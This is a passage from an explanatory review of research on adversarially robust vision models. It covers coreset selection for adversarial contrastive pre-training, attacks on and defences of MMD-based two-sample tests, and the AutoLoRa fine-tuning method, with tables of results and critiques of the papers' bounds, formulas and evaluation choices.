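Trying every subset is impossible, so the method looks one training step ahead. Training on a batch moves the model's parameters against the gradient of the batch's loss. If the gradient of the validation divergence points the same way, the step lowers the divergence too. The selection works as follows:

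1. Divide the training pictures into batches of 512 and compute the gradient of the ACL loss for each batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the total divergence on the validation pictures.
3. Multiply each batch's gradient by the validation gradient (a dot product) and add the batch with the highest result to the coreset.
4. Update a copy of the model with that batch's gradient, then return to step 2 until the coreset is full.

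A dot product also grows with the length of the gradients, so the method favours batches whose gradients are large or well aligned. CIFAR-10 is split into only 98 batches, and a 20% coreset contains 19 of them. Training begins with a warm-up on all the pictures, usually for a tenth of the epochs, and the method then picks a new coreset every 10 or 20 epochs. To save time, it uses fewer attack steps and only the gradients of the network's last part.

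The paper gives a guarantee for this greedy search. Let G be minus the total validation divergence after one step, and G* its best possible value for a coreset of n pictures. The greedy choice then satisfies

G ≥ G* − (G* + nσ) · e^(−1/(2σ − 1)).

The constant σ is always above 1 and grows with the size of the gradients and of the datasets. Even at its limit of 1, the term for a coreset of 10,000 pictures is nσ/e, or about 3,700. G* can't be positive, so it reduces the slack somewhat, but the greedy choice could still be thousands of units of divergence worse than the best one. At σ = 2 the term is about 14,300.

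The guarantee is this loose because the proof adds σ to the function for each picture in the coreset. The theorem about greedy search applies only to a function that grows with every picture added, and G may not. Adding σ makes the function grow, but the amount added doesn't depend on which pictures are chosen, so the case for the method has to rest on its experimental results.

### Faster training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

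On CIFAR-10, using a 20% coreset cut DynACL's training time from 42.9 hours to 13.1, while its robust accuracy after standard linear fine-tuning fell only from 45.05% to 44.32%. Plain ACL lost about two points with a coreset, falling from 39.19% to 37.21%, but a random 20% of the data reached only 29.87%. Selecting the coreset takes time, but a random subset given a longer warm-up and 18.7 hours of training still reached only 31.62%, while the coreset reached 37.21% in 13.0 hours. ACL with a single-step attack, which needs less computation, took 21.7 hours and had no robust accuracy.

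The larger test used ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. After the warm-up, the team trained the extractor on 5% of the photographs, then tested it on CIFAR-10. The accuracies are in percent.

| Pre-training | Hours | Standard, linear fine-tuning | Robust, linear fine-tuning | Standard, full fine-tuning | Robust, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
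| Ordinary contrastive learning | 147.4 | 84.36 | 0.01 | 86.63 | 49.71 |
| ACL, random 5% | 94.3 | 68.75 | 15.89 | 84.75 | 50.12 |
| ACL, selected 5% | 111.8 | 70.02 | 22.45 | 85.23 | 52.21 |

Linear fine-tuning, which keeps the extractor frozen, uses standard training here, while full fine-tuning uses adversarial training. With linear fine-tuning, coreset selection gives 6.56 points more robust accuracy than random selection. Ordinary contrastive learning has no robustness in this setting, but its standard accuracy is 14 points higher. After full fine-tuning, the extractor pre-trained without attacks is only 2.5 points less robust than the one trained on the coreset. Developers who can run full fine-tuning therefore gain much less from robust pre-training.

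The team estimated that ACL on the whole collection would take 650.2 hours and did not run it, so this experiment doesn't show how much using a coreset reduces accuracy. The paper's appendix lists 200 warm-up epochs out of 200, which would leave no epochs for training on a coreset. The running times are consistent with 20 warm-up epochs. At 3.25 hours per full epoch, 20 full epochs and 180 epochs on 5% of the pictures take 94.3 hours, which matches the time for random selection.

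Adversarial training with labels does allow a comparison between a coreset and the whole of ImageNet. Training took 341.7 hours on the full dataset and 121.9 hours on a 20% coreset. After full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 59.68% for the full run and 58.13% for the coreset. With a frozen extractor and an adversarially trained classifier, the coreset run was four points lower, at 46.88% against 50.89%.

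### Later work

Researchers disagree about which pictures are worth keeping. Xu's team looked at the five pictures that their method chose most often and found complex backgrounds that made the subject hard to pick out, though five pictures are weak evidence of a pattern. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, instead keep the easy pictures, those whose loss is least sensitive to small changes in the input over the course of training. They report up to 7% higher accuracy under attack than existing coreset methods with ordinary training, and up to 5% with TRADES. Because TRADES uses labels and ACL does not, hard pictures might still be the better choice for ACL.

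*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) criticises most robustness studies of contrastive learning for relying on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. Much of the evidence above relies on such datasets too. The paper also finds the extractor MoCoV3 far more robust than SimCLR, although both use the same kind of contrastive loss. It attributes the difference largely to momentum, a technique in which a slowly changing copy of the network supplies some of the representations. Luo and colleagues used momentum in DynACL, but Xu's team left it out of its version.

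All three fine-tuning tests measure only classification. Kowalczuk et al. (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, attacked extractors on several kinds of vision task. They found that leading adversarial fine-tuning methods, which their developers had tested only on classification, significantly reduced both standard and robust performance on other tasks. They studied fine-tuning rather than Xu's pre-training methods, but good scores on the three tests may also fail to carry over to other uses.

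Other researchers have applied the same ideas in different ways. *AdvQDet* (2024) cites both of Xu's methods and uses adversarial contrastive training to detect attackers who probe a model with repeated queries. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) leaves the pre-trained model unchanged and trains a pre-processor that alters each input before it reaches the model.

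## How did Xu extend adversarial training to fine-tuning and to statistical tests?

Adversarial training needs a quantity that an attacker and a trainer can push in opposite directions. For an image classifier that quantity is the loss, but the method works with other quantities too. In 2022, before his papers on pre-training, Xu applied it to statistical tests. In AutoLoRa (2024), he returned to images and studied how to adapt a robust feature extractor to a new task. The two projects share a rule for choosing step sizes.

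### Testing whether two samples differ

A two-sample test judges whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. A physicist might use one to compare particle collisions that produce Higgs bosons with collisions that don't. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attack tests that assume almost nothing about the shape of the distributions. Researchers also use such tests to detect adversarial images, so an attacker has a reason to fool them.

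Many of these tests use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two data points are:

MMD² = (average k within sample 1) + (average k within sample 2) − 2 · (average k between the samples).

If points from the same sample have an average similarity of 0.5 and points from different samples 0.4, MMD² is 0.2. To find out whether chance could explain a value that large, the test repeatedly shuffles the points between the samples and recomputes MMD². If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values exceed the original, the test rejects the idea that the distributions are the same.

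A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. With large samples, power depends mainly on the test criterion

F = MMD² / σ,

where σ reflects how much the estimate of MMD² varies from one pair of samples to the next. An analyst can therefore make a test more powerful by training its kernel to raise F. The strongest version is a deep kernel, which passes the points through a neural network before comparing them.

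### Hiding a difference

The attacker uses PGD to lower F instead of raising a loss. The attack changes every point in the second sample by at most ε per value and leaves the first sample unchanged.

The step size follows a rule from AutoAttack. It starts at the full budget, and at fixed checkpoints the attack halves it if either of these holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint lowered F.
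- Neither the step size nor the lowest F found so far has changed since the last checkpoint.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best altered sample it has found, so it explores with large steps first and then refines the result with smaller ones.

A sample altered to fool one test may not fool another. The ensemble attack therefore lowers a weighted sum of the criteria of six tests. Two use MMD, one with a deep kernel and one with a simpler Gaussian kernel. Two train a classifier to tell the samples apart, and two compare the samples at a few chosen points or frequencies. The team set the weights by hand for each dataset, giving more weight to the tests that were harder to fool.

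### What the theorem does not prove

Xu and colleagues support the attack with a theorem that gives a lower bound on a test's power under attack. The bound falls as the attack's budget grows, and they take this as a sign that an attack could succeed. But the test's actual power doesn't have to fall with the bound. It could stay at 95% while the bound drops from 90% to 50%.

The theorem also can't be right as printed. Its bound approaches 1 as the training and test samples grow, whatever the budget. But if the second distribution is the first one shifted up by 0.05, and the budget is also 0.05, the attacker can shift every point back down, which turns the second sample into a genuine sample from the first distribution. A test will then report a difference only about 5% of the time, however large the samples are. The proof fails here because it leaves out the attack's average effect on MMD²,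 on the grounds that this effect vanishes as the budget goes to zero.

The shifted distribution shows that an attack can destroy a test's power in one simple case. Measuring how much damage an attack does to tests on realistic data requires experiments.

### How far power fell

The team used five pairs of distributions. Blob and HDGM are synthetic clusters in two and ten dimensions, and Higgs is the collision data. For MNIST, the test must distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones, and for CIFAR-10, cats from dogs. The attack budget was 0.05, except on CIFAR-10, where it was 0.0314, or about 8/255. But the team rescaled pixels to run from −1 to 1, so if the attack worked on the rescaled values, the CIFAR-10 budget was only about 4/255 of the pixel range.

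Without an attack, at least one of the six tests detected the difference every time on all five datasets. Under the white-box ensemble attack, the rate of such detections (the joint power) fell to 0.85 on Blob, 0.73 on HDGM, 0.43 on CIFAR-10 and 0.21 on MNIST. Counting a detection by any one test also produces more false alarms. On Blob, the tests' separate false-alarm rates add up to about 30%, and the team doesn't report the joint rate, so a power of 0.85 is less impressive than it looks.

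Some attacked samples were more alike than samples from the same distribution usually are. On the Higgs dataset, the Gaussian-kernel test reported a difference for 0.2% of attacked pairs, compared with 4.3% of unaltered pairs drawn from a single distribution. An analyst who suspected tampering could look for samples that match too closely.

The attack is much weaker without access to the test's parameters. When the team built the attack on substitute tests trained with different random seeds, joint power on MNIST was 0.75 instead of 0.21. The attacker also has to alter every point in one sample, and large samples require a lot of graphics memory. Xu and colleagues leave attacks that alter fewer points to future work.

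### Training a kernel on attacked samples

Combining more tests is a poor defence against an attack on all of them, so the team trained a deep kernel on attacked pairs. For kernel parameters θ, the goal is

max over θ of min over S̃ of F(S₁, S̃; θ),

where S₁ is the first sample and S̃ is any version of the second within the budget. At each training step, a single-step attack lowers F, and the trainer then adjusts the kernel to raise it again.

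The next table shows the power of the ordinary and robust deep kernels. The ordinary kernel's power without an attack was 1.00 throughout. The last column gives the robust kernel's share of the weights in the attack used to test it.

| Dataset | Ordinary kernel, attacked | Robust kernel, no attack | Robust kernel, attacked | Robust kernel's share of attack weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 8.6% |
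| HDGM | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 15.8% |
| Higgs | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 1.5% |
| MNIST | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.6% |

The defence looks excellent on the two image datasets and poor on the rest. On HDGM it did worse than the ordinary kernel, with and without an attack.

The good results may also be due to how the attack was weighted. The team gave the robust kernel half the weight that the ordinary deep kernel had received in the earlier attack. On MNIST, the ordinary kernel's weight was 1/109, and the attack on the robust kernel put over 99% of its weight on other tests. Across the five datasets, the robust kernel's power falls steadily as its share of the weights rises. The training probably still helped, because the weights aren't strictly comparable (the six criteria have different scales) and a weight of 1/109 was enough to cut the ordinary kernel's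 power on MNIST to 0.09. But the team reports no attack aimed at the robust kernel alone, so 0.98 and 0.91 may be too high.

Xu and colleagues suggest two causes for the failures on HDGM and Higgs, but don't explain the one on Blob. The first is that attacked pairs may be too hard to learn from, a problem that friendly adversarial training addresses with milder attacks. The second is that robust training may need more data. A further experiment supports the first. Training on a mixture of attacked and unaltered pairs brought the kernel's power on unaltered HDGM data back up from 0.61 to 1.00, though its power under attack stayed near zero. The second fits the results less well, since the kernel had 3,000 training points per sample on HDGM and 5,000 on Higgs, but only 500 on each image dataset.

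### Fine-tuning with two conflicting goals

AutoLoRa takes a feature extractor already trained on attacked images and adapts it to a new labeled task, aiming for accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. Ordinary robust fine-tuning trains the whole network on two objectives at once. The natural objective rewards correct labels on unaltered images, and the adversarial objective rewards giving an attacked image the same answer as the original.

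*AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that these objectives pull the extractor in different directions. The team measured the cosine similarity between the objectives' gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. On a dataset of textures, the similarity was negative throughout training. It was also negative throughout for TWINS, the previous best method, which trains two copies of the network with shared weights. One copy keeps the pre-training averages that the network uses to rescale its internal values, and the other updates them.

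AutoLoRa separates the objectives with a low-rank branch. The branch is a correction to the extractor's weights, written as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For a 512-by-512 weight matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together have 8,192 entries instead of 262,144. Over the whole network, the branch adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. For a picture x with label y and its attacked version x̃, the loss is

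λ₁ · CE(branch on x, y) + (1 − λ₁) · CE(extractor on x̃, y) + λ₂ · KL(extractor on x̃, branch on x).

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and KL is the KL divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities. "Branch" means the extractor with the correction added. The first term trains only the correction and the final classifier, so the natural objective no longer changes the extractor directly. The last term trains the extractor to give an attacked picture the answer that the branch gives for the original. After training, the developer discards the branch, so the finished model is no slower.

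The weights depend on a, the branch's accuracy on unaltered training pictures:

λ₁ = 1 − a and λ₂ = 6a.

When a is 20%, the weights of the three terms are 0.8, 0.2 and 1.2. When a is 80%, they are 0.2, 0.8 and 4.8. Training therefore begins mostly with unaltered pictures and shifts towards attacked ones as the teacher improves.

Xu and colleagues also report that AutoLoRa raises the gradient similarity on textures to between about 0.7 and 0.8, but this figure isn't directly comparable with those for the older methods. For the older methods, they compared the gradients of the natural and adversarial objectives. For AutoLoRa, they compared the gradients of the two terms that train the extractor, both of which concern attacked pictures. The accuracy of the resulting models is better evidence for the branch.

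### A learning-rate rule with a reversed sign

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, much as the step size sets how far each attack step moves the data. AutoLoRa therefore reuses AutoAttack's rule for halving the step size. The rate starts at 0.01, and every few epochs the method checks whether robust accuracy on a validation set is still improving.

The formula for the first condition appears to be backwards. An attack on F makes progress when F falls, so too few falls should trigger a smaller step. Training makes progress when accuracy rises, but the printed formula still counts falls and halves the rate if there are few of them. With checks every four epochs, this condition would halve the rate after four straight improvements and leave it unchanged after four straight declines.

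The formula was already reversed in the preprint of *AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023). The final version keeps the formula but adds a written description of halving the learning rate when accuracy fails to increase. If the experiments followed the formula, the learning rate would have dropped at nearly every check, and training would have stopped after about 40 of the planned 60 epochs.

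The rule for halving the learning rate may not matter much. On CIFAR-100, AutoLoRa reached a robust accuracy of 27.48% with the rule. With a conventional schedule, it reached 27.51%, 27.21% and 27.33% for starting learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.03. TWINS scored 23.51%, 25.45% and 1.00% at the same three rates, the last no better than guessing among a hundred classes. The low-rank branch, rather than the halving rule, seems to make training stable.

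### Six image tasks

The team fine-tuned ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, which other researchers had adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet with labels. The table compares TWINS and AutoLoRa on ResNet-18. All figures are percentages, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

| Task | Robust, TWINS | Robust, AutoLoRa | Standard, TWINS | Standard, AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
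| CIFAR-10 | 47.89 | 48.95 | 85.27 | 84.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.45 | 27.48 | 63.03 | 62.10 |
| Textures (DTD-57) | 20.87 | 21.91 | 49.07 | 48.72 |
| Dog breeds (DOG-120) | 9.35 | 10.75 | 48.73 | 48.57 |
| Bird species (CUB-200) | 15.95 | 16.62 | 51.62 | 51.00 |
| Objects (Caltech-256) | 38.23 | 39.00 | 65.22 | 64.16 |

With the smaller network, AutoLoRa raised robust accuracy on all six tasks but traded away some standard accuracy, which fell on all six, usually by less than robust accuracy rose. With ResNet-50, robust accuracy again rose on all six, by between 0.27 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.03 points on the dog-breed task. Standard accuracy rose on three tasks and fell on three.

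The team ran each method three times, and all twelve gains in robust accuracy over TWINS were statistically significant by its test. But it chose each run's best checkpoint by accuracy on attacked test pictures, although it had set aside 5% of the training data for validation. This makes every method look somewhat better than it would in use. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute scores, because the team used the same procedure for every method.

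### How parameter-free is it?

In the 2023 preprint, Xu and colleagues called AutoLoRa "parameter-free". They dropped the phrase from the final paper, though the RobustSSL benchmark's website still uses it. AutoLoRa comes with preset values for the rank (8), the starting learning rate (0.01), the factor in λ₂ (6), and the intervals and thresholds of the halving rule. The final paper lists the factor of 6 as a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training.

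The team also fixed the exponent on a in both weights at 1, although the method is sensitive to this choice. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a 10-step PGD attack was 32.71% with the default exponent of 1, 20.21% with an exponent of 5, and 33.57% with an exponent of 0.5.

AutoLoRa doesn't need a new search for settings on each task. The team used one set of defaults on all six tasks, while TWINS used settings that its developers had searched for separately on each task. Beating a tuned method without tuning for each task is useful in practice, although the defaults came from experiments on some of the same datasets.

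### A second look at Xu's pre-trained models

Xu's team also used AutoLoRa to re-test extractors that it had pre-trained with DynACL on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with and without adversarial invariant regularization. This regularization is a penalty meant to make representations independent of style. For the re-test, the team adapted the extractors to STL-10.

Better fine-tuning shrank some of the penalty's largest gains. When the team moved an extractor from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 with adversarial linear fine-tuning, the penalty raised robust accuracy by 2.11 points and standard accuracy by 7.61. With AutoLoRa, it raised them by 0.31 and 1.70. For the move from CIFAR-100, the penalty raised standard accuracy by 2.85 points with linear fine-tuning but lowered it by 2.72 with AutoLoRa. The penalised extractors still had higher robust accuracy in all six AutoLoRa comparisons, but never by as much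 as 0.4 points. Much of the earlier advantage may have come from fine-tuning settings that suited the plain DynACL extractors badly.

### Other approaches to robust fine-tuning

The choice of pre-trained feature extractor can affect robustness more than the choice of fine-tuning method. On texture images, AutoLoRa reached 27.34% robust accuracy under 10-step PGD when the extractor had been pre-trained against attacks with a budget of 4/255, but only 9.63% when it had been pre-trained without attacks. TWINS, another fine-tuning method, reached 24.87% and 8.72% from the same two extractors.

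*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) deals with the harder case. It traces the poor results to the start of training, when a robust objective keeps the model from adapting to its new task. Its remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, varies the attack's strength during training. In tests with six pre-trained models and five datasets, this consistently improved performance averaged over a range of attack strengths. AutoLoRa also introduces the adversarial objective gradually, but by changing the weights in the loss while keeping the attack's budget fixed at 8/255.

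*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, 2024) found that when a feature extractor is already robust, training only a linear classifier can beat fine-tuning the whole network on some datasets, because it preserves the robustness from pre-training. Hua's method therefore trains the classifier on attacked pictures first and then fine-tunes from there. AutoLoRa starts with a random classifier, so it might benefit from the same first step.

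*Mixture of Adversarial LoRAs* (Yang, Liu and Wei, 2024) uses low-rank branches differently, training a pool of them at various levels of robustness and merging them at test time, for tasks with only a few labelled examples. *AutoLoRA* (Zhang, Qiang and colleagues, 2024) has almost the same name as Xu's method, but it learns which rank to use for each layer of a language model and is unrelated to adversarial attacks.
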